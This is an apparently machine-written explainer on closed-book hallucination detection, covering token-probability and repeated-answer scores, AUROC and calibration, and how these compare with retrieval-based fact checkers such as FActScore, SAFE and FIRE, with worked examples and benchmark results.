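# Closed-book hallucination detection: scoring a language model's answers without looking anything up

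## What is closed-book hallucination detection?

Closed-book hallucination detection is the task of judging whether a language model's answer is false without consulting any document, database or search engine. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a hallucination is a fluent but false answer. A detector gives each answer a confidence score, usually from 0 to 1, that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct, and flags answers with low scores. The score comes from the model itself, for instance from the probabilities it assigned to its own words or from whether it gives the same answer when asked again.

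Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, call this "zero-resource" detection because it needs no source documents, reference answers or internet access. They say it is useful because organisations generate more answers than people can review, and checking only a random sample is a poor safeguard where errors have serious consequences, as in healthcare or finance. If each answer comes with a score, an organisation can block the doubtful ones or send them to a person.

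### How a model comes to write something false

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever it has written so far. The software picks one token, often with some randomness, and adds it to the text. Then the model computes a new set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, which Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark for hallucination detectors, write in a form equivalent to this one, for a question Q and an answer A made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ:

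$$P(A \mid Q) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(a_j \mid Q, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its test of factual recall with a question about the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. Suppose a model writes "28.0" as three tokens, "28", "." and "0", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.99 and 0.6. The probability of the whole answer is their product, about 0.24.

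This procedure does not check whether the number is correct. The probabilities reflect which text tends to follow which. An enormous number of training texts contain examples of grammar, units and the tone of a reference book, but very few give the heating value of coke, so a model can get the form of the answer right and the figure wrong. Benchmarks add to the problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that most of them reward a correct guess and do not penalise a wrong one, which favours models that always answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models tend to produce a plausible false answer when they are uncertain, instead of responding that they have no answer. Most closed-book detectors try to exploit this link between uncertainty and error.

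### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience measures this tendency. Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that benchmarks AI models, and their test gives the model no documents or tools and instructs it to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, puts 3,000 questions to each model, once each. The firm's "hallucination rate" is really a guessing rate:

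$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not get right. The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate is not the share of all the model's answers that are false.

By this measure the problem persists, though very unevenly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the highest setting for reasoning effort. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both stood at 50%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. OpenAI's models have improved all the same: on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured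 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor. (The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, so rates from before and after it are not directly comparable.)

A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model can achieve one by often declining to answer. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. A model that knows a lot can still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Its guessing rate is therefore about 57%, since it failed to get 21% of the questions right. About one in eight of the answers it gives on this deliberately hard test is wrong, and nothing identifies which ones are wrong.

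### From answer to flag

A detector tries to supply the mark. For the coke question, which the model answered with "28.0", one simple detector asks the model the same question five more times, with the randomness switched on, and counts how many of the new answers match the original. If the new answers are 24.8, 26.5, 28.0, 31.2 and 24.8, one in five matches, so the confidence score is 0.2. If the operator has set a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the answer because its score is below the threshold. Bouchard and Chauhan give the same rule in general form, predicting a hallucination if s(y) < τ, where s(y) is the score of an answer y and τ is the threshold. How to choose τ depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

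The detector in this example shows only that the model doesn't repeat 28.0 consistently, not that the right figure is 24.8. If the model had written 24.8 first and then the same five answers, the score would have been 0.4, and the detector would have flagged a correct answer. If the model had learned 28.0 from a faulty table and repeated it every time, the score would have been a perfect 1. This last case is a confident error, a false answer that the model gives high probability or repeats every time.

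Researchers do use correct answers when they test a detector, because they have to know which of its flags were right. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compares each response with reference answers and labels it correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The researchers drop the abstentions and measure how well the detector's scores separate hallucinations from correct answers. Some detectors also train on labelled answers like these, but none receives the reference answer to the question it is scoring.

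### Closed-book answering and closed-book scoring

"Closed-book" can describe the model or the scorer. AA-Omniscience is closed-book in the sense that the model answers from memory. In closed-book detection, the scorer computes the score without retrieving anything, whether or not the model used retrieval to answer.

The difference matters when the prompt already contains a document. An analyst might paste in a company's annual filing and ask for last year's operating income. The model then reads the filing and may hardly rely on its memory. A detector that scores the answer from its token probabilities, or by asking again with the same filing attached, is still closed-book because it fetches no evidence of its own. When a model answers from memory and a checker then looks the claim up in an encyclopedia, the method is retrieval-based fact checking.

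Li and colleagues test the same detectors on questions with and without an accompanying passage. Some of their 17 datasets, such as TriviaQA, contain only questions. Others, such as SQuAD v2, also supply a passage that should contain the answer or, in some cases, deliberately omits it.

### What counts as a hallucination

Most benchmarks count every incorrect answer as a hallucination. Bouchard and Chauhan define a hallucination as any nonfactual content, so a single false detail is enough for a long response to count as one. Short answers can also be hard to classify. Jackson and colleagues grade "25" as partially correct on the coke question because it is accurate but lacks the decimal place, and their formula does not count it as a wrong answer. A benchmark with only two labels would have to mark it either correct or incorrect.

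Some researchers use the narrower term "confabulation" for a false answer that is also arbitrary, meaning the model could as easily have given a different one. The unstable 28.0 is a confabulation. If the model had learned that figure from a faulty table and repeated it every time, the answer would mislead a reader just as much but would not count as one. A detector can therefore catch confabulations well and still score poorly on a benchmark that counts all errors.

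In a third usage, an answer is a hallucination if it departs from a supplied text. Kang and colleagues separate factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or invent them, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt, the text in it or the answer's own logic. An answer can contain one kind of error without the other. If a filing contains a misprint, a model that copies it gives a false answer, and a model that corrects it from memory gives a true answer that contradicts the filing. A score that works for one kind of error need not work for the other, so a result means little without knowing which kind the test counted.

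### Four kinds of signal

Closed-book detectors use four kinds of signal. Token-probability methods compute a score from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. Repeated-answer methods sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree. Self-assessment methods ask a model how likely the answer is to be correct. Activation methods look for signs of error in the numbers the model computes internally while it reads and writes.

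They differ in what a user must have at hand:

| Signal | When the model alone is enough | What other versions need |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | When the provider discloses them | Usually nothing more |
| Repeated answers | When the scorer compares wording only | An entailment model, to compare meaning |
| Self-assessment | When the model judges its own answer | A second model as judge |
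| Internal activations | For a few methods, if the user can run the model and read its internal states | Labelled examples, to train a probe |

An entailment model is a separate, smaller model that classifies one text as implying, contradicting or being neutral towards another. A scorer can use it to recognise that "Paris" and "It is the French capital, Paris" are the same answer. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict correctness from the language model's internal activations. Li and colleagues use 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Tuning the weights in a weighted average of several scores, as Bouchard and Chauhan do, also requires labelled answers.

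The choice of method often depends on what access the user has to the model. Many commercial services do not disclose token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan, for example, could not compute scores based on them for GPT-3.5 because their version did not provide them. Internal activations are mostly unavailable unless the model's weights can be downloaded. Repeated answers and self-assessment work with any model that accepts questions, but they require extra calls to it.

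Research papers usually classify the methods by how much access to the model they need, but they use the same labels differently. Bouchard and Chauhan call token-probability scores "white-box", while Li and colleagues call them "gray-box" and keep "white-box" for methods that read internal activations. Semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings. Bouchard and Chauhan compute it from the texts alone and call it "black-box", while Li and colleagues call it "gray-box". Naming the signal a method uses, such as token probabilities or internal activations, avoids this confusion.

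### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simpler reading: the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Here are four answers with invented scores from two detectors:

| Answer | Correct? | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
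| 1 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | No | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 4 | No | 0.30 | 0.96 |

Two correct and two wrong answers make four pairs. Detector A scores the correct answer higher in three of them, so its AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. It fails on the pair where correct answer 3 (0.70) scores below wrong answer 2 (0.80). Detector B ranks all four pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 1, the maximum. Random scores would give an AUROC near 0.5. The detectors that Li and colleagues ran on question answering by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, had average AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.82.

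Although detector B has an AUROC of 1, its scores are badly misleading if read as probabilities. They average 0.975, but only half of the answers are correct. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are correct, so about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all of B's scores by ten would leave its AUROC at 1. A detector can also match the overall frequency without separating correct answers from incorrect ones. If it gave all four answers 0.5, it would match that frequency exactly, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because each tied pair counts as half.

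A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. One score in Bouchard and Chauhan's collection measures the similarity between answers on a scale from −1 to 1, then converts it to the 0 to 1 range by adding 1 and dividing by 2. Answers with a similarity of zero therefore score 0.5, but this doesn't mean they have an even chance of being right. Reviewers can still use such a score to pick out the most doubtful tenth of a day's answers. But before anyone can use it to tell a reader how likely a particular answer is to be true, someone has to check the scores against graded answers and adjust them.

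## How does it differ from checking answers against retrieved sources?

A retrieval-based fact checker fetches documents and checks whether they support an answer, whereas a closed-book detector uses only the model's own signals. Each method makes mistakes that the other would avoid.

### How a retrieval-based checker works

Two early systems set the pattern for checking long answers. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a checker of the same name and used it to compare chatbots' biographies of people with Wikipedia. SAFE followed in 2024 and searches Google instead. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe both systems and compare them. The steps are roughly these:

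1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that someone can check alone.
2. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title. It also drops claims that have nothing to do with the question.
3. The checker fetches evidence. FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia. In SAFE, a language model writes a Google query, reads the results and writes another, five times per claim by default.
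4. A language model reads the evidence next to the claim and decides whether the evidence supports it.

The final score is the share of supported claims, so a biography with 21 supported claims out of 30 gets 70%. Splitting an answer into claims matters because a sentence can be partly right. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

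### One claim, two checks

Zhao and colleagues give an example from a generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which correctly states that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore checks the claim only against Flaherty's Wikipedia page, which doesn't name the director, so it marks the claim as unsupported. A checker that searches more widely can find the film's own page and mark the claim as supported.

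A closed-book scorer can give a model the claim and ask "True or False?" without supplying a passage. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.93 and the threshold is 0.5, the claim passes regardless of the gap in Flaherty's page. But the model might also give 0.93 to a claim naming the wrong director, if it had learned the wrong name.

A reviewer who doubts the first verdict can open the film's page and read the credit, but the score of 0.93 comes with no source to check. Any explanation the model writes for its verdict comes from the same memory, so it is not independent evidence. Sources help only if somebody reads them. Min and colleagues found that Perplexity, a chatbot with a search engine, gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

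With ChatGPT as the judge and no retrieved passages, the closed-book version of the checker estimated that 82% of the claims in biographies by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, were supported. Human annotators put the figure at 42.5%. With Wikipedia passages in the prompt, the estimate fell to 47.6%. These models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones can recall many more facts, but the error is typical of a judge that marks any plausible claim as supported.

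### What each check costs

Retrieval-based checking is expensive because a long answer contains so many claims. Human annotators cost Min and colleagues $4 per biography. Zhao and colleagues compared three automatic checkers with the majority verdict of three people who had full access to the internet, on 786 claims:

| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
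| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE, the researchers' own design, checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. It agreed with people more often than SAFE did, with far fewer searches. The researchers noticed that SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, or noise that misled the judge.

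*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) compares SAFE, which searches for evidence, with a checker that cannot search, using OpenAI's GPT-4o on 559 claims from three datasets. SAFE cost $9.27 in model calls and searches, and the checker without search cost $1.70. Success on false claims was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of false claims a checker catches with the share of its flags that are right. SAFE scored 0.71, 0.65 and 0.65 on the three datasets, and the checker without search scored 0.57, 0.65 and 0.71. Search clearly improved the score only on the first dataset, which the researchers think contains rarer facts.

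### When the documents or the memory are wrong

A model can check claims less accurately with irrelevant documents than with none. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims, and varied only the evidence in the prompt. The model labelled 81.0% correctly from the claim alone, 87.3% with evidence chosen by human annotators, and 38.1% with passages from a simple word-matching retriever.

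That drop probably overstates the danger. A modern search engine finds better passages than word matching does, and the sample is small. Opus 4.8 is also much newer than AVeriTeC, which came out in 2023, so its training data may include published fact checks of these claims. But the errors are realistic. For a true claim that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%, the retriever returned a snippet about a different arm of the trial, with a figure of 70%, and the checker called the claim refuted.

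Memory can be missing or false as well. Xie and colleagues went through 135 wrong verdicts from their checker, which uses both memory and search. They attributed 16 to false knowledge in the model and 30 to evidence that was absent, incomplete or inaccurate. (Many of the rest came from faulty reasoning, unclear claims or wrong labels in the datasets.)

A model's memory also goes out of date because its training data stops at some point. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) uses facts from after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models it tests. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly (23.3%).

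A closed-book detector may catch wrong answers about an event that is entirely new to the model, since the model has to guess and its guesses may vary. Errors about facts that have changed are harder to detect. If a company replaced its chief executive last month, the model may have seen the old name on thousands of pages and can confidently repeat that wrong name every time.

Documents also become outdated, and an old web page would support the old name just as firmly. But a page often shows a date, and an operator can replace an outdated page without retraining the model.

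### "Supported" and "true"

Min and colleagues check whether a given source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, because sources conflict and readers trust different ones. The claim about Taylor Hackford is true, but Flaherty's page doesn't support it. A source can also support a false claim. Wikipedia's text credited the producer Sajid Nadiadwala with "various" awards for the film *Kick*, while a table on the site listed only one. Perplexity repeated the text, and a judge that saw only Wikipedia's sentence would call the false claim supported.

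"Not supported" can also mean either that a source directly contradicts a claim or that annotators inferred the error from a whole page. The researchers looked at 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found that 13 each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. Annotators inferred the error in another seven, usually because the page didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. These inferred verdicts are much weaker, since the page may be incomplete.

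A closed-book score is supposed to reflect whether an answer is true, without comparing it to a source. That suits questions with no agreed reference text, but not an analyst who needs to know whether a summary matches a particular company filing.

### A direct comparison

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tests the two approaches on the same claims. It uses about 52,700 atomic claims from nine datasets, some written by people, some by language models and some from templates such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". It compares 18 methods on three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini.

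For the search baseline, they gave the model the top five snippets from a Google search on each claim and asked for a brief explanation and a verdict. They also ran this without the snippets. The best closed-book method was their own, INTRA, an activation probe that combines signals from the model's middle layers. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
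|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with five search snippets | 77.7 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| INTRA, no search | 77.7 | 72.8 | 69.5 | 73.3 |
| Verdict, no search | 74.7 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 72.0 |

INTRA tied with search on Llama and did worse on the other two models. In a timing test on Ministral, INTRA took 56 milliseconds per claim and search took 950, so INTRA was about 17 times as fast (the researchers round this to 20). On a second measure, which puts more weight on whether flagged claims are really false, the averages were almost equal, at 69.0 for INTRA and 68.9 for search.

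INTRA and search tie on Llama in large part because of PopQA, a collection of questions about famous and obscure subjects. INTRA was trained on claims based on PopQA, and on PopQA claims it had not seen, it scored 89.3, against 72.8 for search. Over the other eight datasets, search leads by 78.3 to 76.2.

The benefit of searching was just as uneven. With Llama, the snippets raised the score on AVeriTeC from 62.9 to 74.4 and on X-Fact, a set of claims in 25 languages, from 51.9 to 73.3, but they brought no improvement on the other seven datasets. Part of the gain on X-Fact may come from refusals, because models that had to give a verdict from memory declined up to 58% of the time on claims in languages other than English. Five snippets also provide little evidence, and a checker that opened whole pages might have done better.

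OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a larger model from 2025, scored 84.0 on average without search and beat Llama with search on every dataset except X-Fact. The benefit of search therefore depends on how much the model already knows, and the results for small models probably overstate it for today's leading models. They may also understate it for recent events, since most of the datasets are from 2023 or earlier.

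The researchers also split the PopQA claims into five groups by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets. INTRA was the best closed-book method in all five, though the same caution applies as before because it was trained on PopQA. Asking the model for a verdict worked comparatively well for the most obscure subjects, but its advantage shrank as popularity rose. Scoring claims by the probability of their wording showed the opposite pattern and failed on the rarest subjects. Obscurity remains a problem even with search. Min and colleagues found that Perplexity's accuracy also fell sharply for rarer people.

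Unlike most work on closed-book detection, this study tests methods that use only the text of a claim, which may come from a person or another model, without the question that prompted it. The study therefore leaves out repeated-answer methods, which need to ask the original question again. Token probabilities also have a different meaning here. They show how strongly a model preferred its chosen words when it scores its own answer, but how predictable the wording is when it scores someone else's sentence, so a true sentence can get a low probability because it is oddly phrased. For these reasons, the study's ranking may not hold for detectors that score a model's own answers.

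### Searching only when the score is low

A system can also combine the two approaches by computing a closed-book score first and searching only if the score is low. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), retrieval is worthwhile when it removes more uncertainty than it adds through irrelevant or conflicting documents. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) gives some evidence that a score can help decide when to search. On two question-answering datasets, accuracy without retrieval fell steadily as the method accepted answers with less certain token probabilities.

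In Xie and colleagues' checker, FIRE, the model at each step either gives a verdict, if it is confident, or writes a search query. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE cut the cost of model calls by an average factor of 7.6 and the cost of searches by 16.5 compared with other checkers, with similar accuracy. Forcing at least one search for every claim raised the cost and didn't improve the results.

FIRE relies on the model's own confidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with two measurements. The first, certainty, is usually the gap between the probabilities of a "true" and a "false" verdict, so probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25 give a certainty of 0.45. To measure the second, consistency, the model explains the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and an entailment model measures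 how far the explanations contradict each other. If both measurements are high, the system answers from memory. If only one is high, it runs a targeted search, and if both are low, it searches repeatedly.

With GPT-4o, the method raised F1 on false claims from FIRE's 0.66 to 0.76 on HoVER, a dataset whose claims combine several facts, and from 0.58 to 0.62 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. It also did better than FIRE when it used FIRE's search module and changed only the trigger, so the improvement doesn't come just from better searching.

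In question answering, the gains are smaller. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, asked models from three families for an answer and a stated confidence, then retrieved passages only for the low-confidence questions. Across six benchmarks, this method averaged an F1 of 0.483, compared with 0.467 for always retrieving and 0.401 for never retrieving. F1 here measures word overlap with the correct answer. The method also fetched 20.4% fewer passages than always retrieving, but stated confidence only weakly predicted which questions would benefit from retrieval, with an AUROC of 0.628.

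Results also depend on which score is used to trigger retrieval. In *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025), a trigger based on the distance between sampled answers reached an F1 of 0.605, compared with 0.552 for constant retrieval and 0.411 for a trigger based on grouping answers by meaning. In another comparison in the paper, constant retrieval scored higher but needed almost twice as many searches.

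Letting a model search again when it is unsure can't make up for a bad search. Usmanova and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 request a second round of passages when it wasn't confident after the first. It did so for a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims, and accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6%, but the model had reached 81.0% with no documents.

The system can also make the opposite mistake and not search when it should. If a company replaced its chief executive last month and the model still confidently names the old one, the score stays high and the system answers from memory. For facts that change often, such as prices and office-holders, it is safer to search regardless of the score.

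## What do the token probabilities of a single answer show?

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a detector can score an answer from these probabilities without generating a second one. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that such scores add no delay or cost beyond generating the answer. The probabilities depend partly on the model's confidence in the fact, but also on things unrelated to truth, such as phrasing.

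### The main scores

Let pⱼ be the probability of the j-th token in an answer of n tokens, given the question and the tokens before it. The sequence probability is the product of all these numbers. Three other common scores use nothing else either:

$$\text{geometric mean} = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j\Big)^{1/n}$$

$$\text{minimum} = \min_j \, p_j \qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_j\Big)$$

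Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The sequence probability is their product, 0.36. The geometric mean is the cube root of that, 0.71, and the minimum is 0.5. The perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean, or 1.41, so a high perplexity means low confidence. Perplexity and the geometric mean always rank answers in opposite orders, so a detector gains nothing by using both.

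Token entropy also takes into account the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. At position j, it adds up over every token v in the vocabulary:

$$H_j = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid Q, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1}) \, \log P(v \mid Q, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

If the token with probability 0.5 has a single rival, also at 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If it has fifty rivals at 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65. The minimum score is 0.5 in both cases, but the entropy is higher when the remaining probability is spread over many tokens.

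Each token position has its own entropy, so a detector has to combine the values. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) used the highest entropy in each claim because it worked noticeably better than the average in early tests.

### Length, wording and filler

Sequence probability penalises long answers. If a model writes 100 tokens and gives each a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.37, about the same as for the three-token answer above. "The capital of France is Paris" will usually score lower than "Paris", although both make the same claim.

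The geometric mean corrects for length, but it can hide a single unlikely token. In a sentence of 30 tokens where a date has a probability of 0.1 and every other token has 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.92. The minimum is 0.1, which reveals the model's doubt about the date. But the minimum would be just as low if the date were certain and the unlikely token were an unusual adjective.

Averages over tokens can also rise as a wrong answer gets longer. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a request for an explanation about Obama, paired with the answer "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". The model's confidence is near zero for "Harry Potter", which doesn't fit the question, but close to the maximum from "Philosopher" on, because the beginning of the title makes the rest predictable.

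The score can also fall because a model could phrase the same fact in several ways. If it is equally likely to write "film" or "movie", each word gets at most half of the probability, which lowers the score just as uncertainty about the fact would. Words such as "the" and "of" also count towards the score, even though they carry no facts.

Which score works best depends on the questions. Bouchard and Chauhan compared the minimum with the geometric mean on six datasets, using Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, a model long since superseded. The minimum had the higher F1 on four of them, including both sets of open factual questions, and the geometric mean had the higher F1 on the two sets of arithmetic problems. Even these simple scores helped identify correct answers. On SVAMP, one of the arithmetic sets, the model got 70% of all questions right, but 85% of those where the better of the two scores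 was above 0.6.

### Separating doubt about facts from doubt about words

Fadeeva and colleagues try to exclude uncertainty that is irrelevant to whether an answer is correct. When a model writes about someone's education, its probabilities may be split between giving the subject and giving the year of graduation, or between calling the subject "painting" and calling it "art". Neither split suggests an error, but a split between "painting" and "acting" may mean that the model has not learned what the person studied.

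Their score, claim-conditioned probability, takes the ten most likely candidates for each word and puts each one in place of the original. An entailment model then compares the new text with the old. A candidate that implies the original counts as the same claim, and one that contradicts it counts as a rival. The method ignores neutral candidates, since they would begin a different kind of claim. The score for a word is:

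$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{total probability of candidates with the same meaning}}{\text{total probability of candidates with the same or a contradictory meaning}}$$

Suppose a model writes "She graduated in painting", and the candidates for the last word are "painting" (0.40), "art" (0.20), "acting" (0.15), "sculpture" (0.05) and "1985" (0.20). If the entailment model classifies "art" as the same claim and "1985" as neutral, the score is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75, compared with a plain token probability of 0.40. Words such as "in" automatically score 1, and the confidence in an atomic claim is the product of its words' scores.

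The researchers tested this on biographies of 100 famous people, with FActScore, the Wikipedia-based checker, supplying the labels. The table shows AUROC for the English biographies:

| Model | Claim-conditioned probability | Best of four other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The improvement is consistent, but the results are weak. GPT-3.5 may have done worst partly because OpenAI's interface returned only five candidates per word. The new score reached just 0.56 on biographies that GPT-4 wrote in Arabic. Scores also became less reliable further into a biography, perhaps because models start with easy facts and move on to obscure ones.

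On 100 claims by Vicuna that people had labelled, claim-conditioned probability, a closed-book score, reached 0.78, while FActScore, which has access to Wikipedia, reached 0.72. With so few claims, the gap could be due to chance. Claim-conditioned probability added only 8% to the running time, or 3% with a smaller entailment model, not counting the work of splitting the text into claims.

### Finding the false details in a long answer

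In *HalluEntity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested whether token probabilities can show which details in a long biography are wrong. They took 157 biographies by GPT-3.5 and converted claim labels into labels for individual words and short phrases, which they call entities. In "Lanny Flaherty is an American actor born on December 18, 1949", for example, "American" is correct and the date is false. Of the 18,785 entities, 15% were false.

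Seventeen open models then read the biographies and assigned a probability to each token. Scores based on individual token probabilities flagged far too many entities. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with each score at the threshold that gave its best F1:

| Score | AUROC | Flags that were right | False entities caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
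| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

Since 15% of the entities were false, flagging at random would be right 15% of the time. Plain token probability did barely better. The results for claim-conditioned probability are about what you would get by flagging nearly every entity.

Token probability is unreliable partly because the models grew more confident as a sentence went on, even though errors became more common. In the first six words of a sentence, 9% of the content was false, compared with 36% in the last six. Token probability therefore raised false alarms early in a sentence and missed errors late. The Harry Potter title shows how this can happen, since once a wrong word is in the text, the words that follow from it look likely.

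SAR and Focus both use more than individual token probabilities. SAR gives more weight to words whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence. Focus considers only keywords such as names, adjusts for how common each word is, and raises the uncertainty of words that depend on earlier uncertain ones. Focus was the best method in every model family, but more than 60% of its flags on Llama were wrong. In a biography of the actress Taral Hicks, it flagged "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale", both correct. All five methods did worst on biographies with few errors, where F1 was around 0.2.

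Larger models rarely improved detection. *HalluEntity* compares two model sizes in each of six families, and detection scores mostly differed by less than 0.01, although Focus improved by 0.12 with the larger Gemma 2.

All these figures come from models scoring text that GPT-3.5 had written, so a low probability may reflect only unfamiliar phrasing. The figures are therefore poor evidence about how well a model's probabilities reveal its own errors, but they do show what to expect when one model scores another's text. Fadeeva and colleagues had already criticised this design and scored each model's own writing instead.

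### The first token of a short answer

Short factual answers are easier to score. If the question is "Who wrote Hamlet?" and the model answers with just a name, its first token commits it to a particular person. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) tested whether the model's uncertainty at that token is enough to predict errors.

They had each model answer in as few words as possible, always choosing the most probable token. They skipped spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", then took the 100 most likely candidates for the first real token and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. First-token confidence is:

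$$\varphi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log p_i$$

The score is 1 if a single candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. It is 0.85 when two candidates split the probability equally and 0.5 when ten do, so the values in between are not probabilities.

The study used 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. For comparison, the researchers drew ten further answers to each question and measured how many agreed in meaning with the original. AUROC was as follows:

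| Dataset and model | Answers correct | First token | Agreement in meaning | Significant lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 0.887 | 0.874 | No |
| PopQA, Mistral 7B | 25% | 0.842 | 0.775 | Yes |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 0.895 | 0.867 | Yes |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 0.794 | 0.778 | No |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 62% | 0.727 | 0.724 | No |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 0.772 | 0.741 | Yes |
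| Mean | 42% | 0.820 | 0.793 | |

First-token confidence scored higher in all six comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only three, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as roughly equal. First-token confidence needs only one answer, while the sampling method needs eleven and an entailment model to compare them. Combining both scores raised AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that sampling mostly detects uncertainty already reflected in the first token's probabilities.

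Agreement on the first word alone averaged only 0.752, even though it measures nearly the same thing. One likely reason is that ten samples can produce only eleven scores, from zero matches to ten, whereas the probabilities are exact.

The researchers also checked whether the score merely reflected the answer's length. On PopQA, the correlation between score and length almost disappeared once they controlled for correctness. On TriviaQA, a small correlation of about −0.18 remained for Llama and Mistral.

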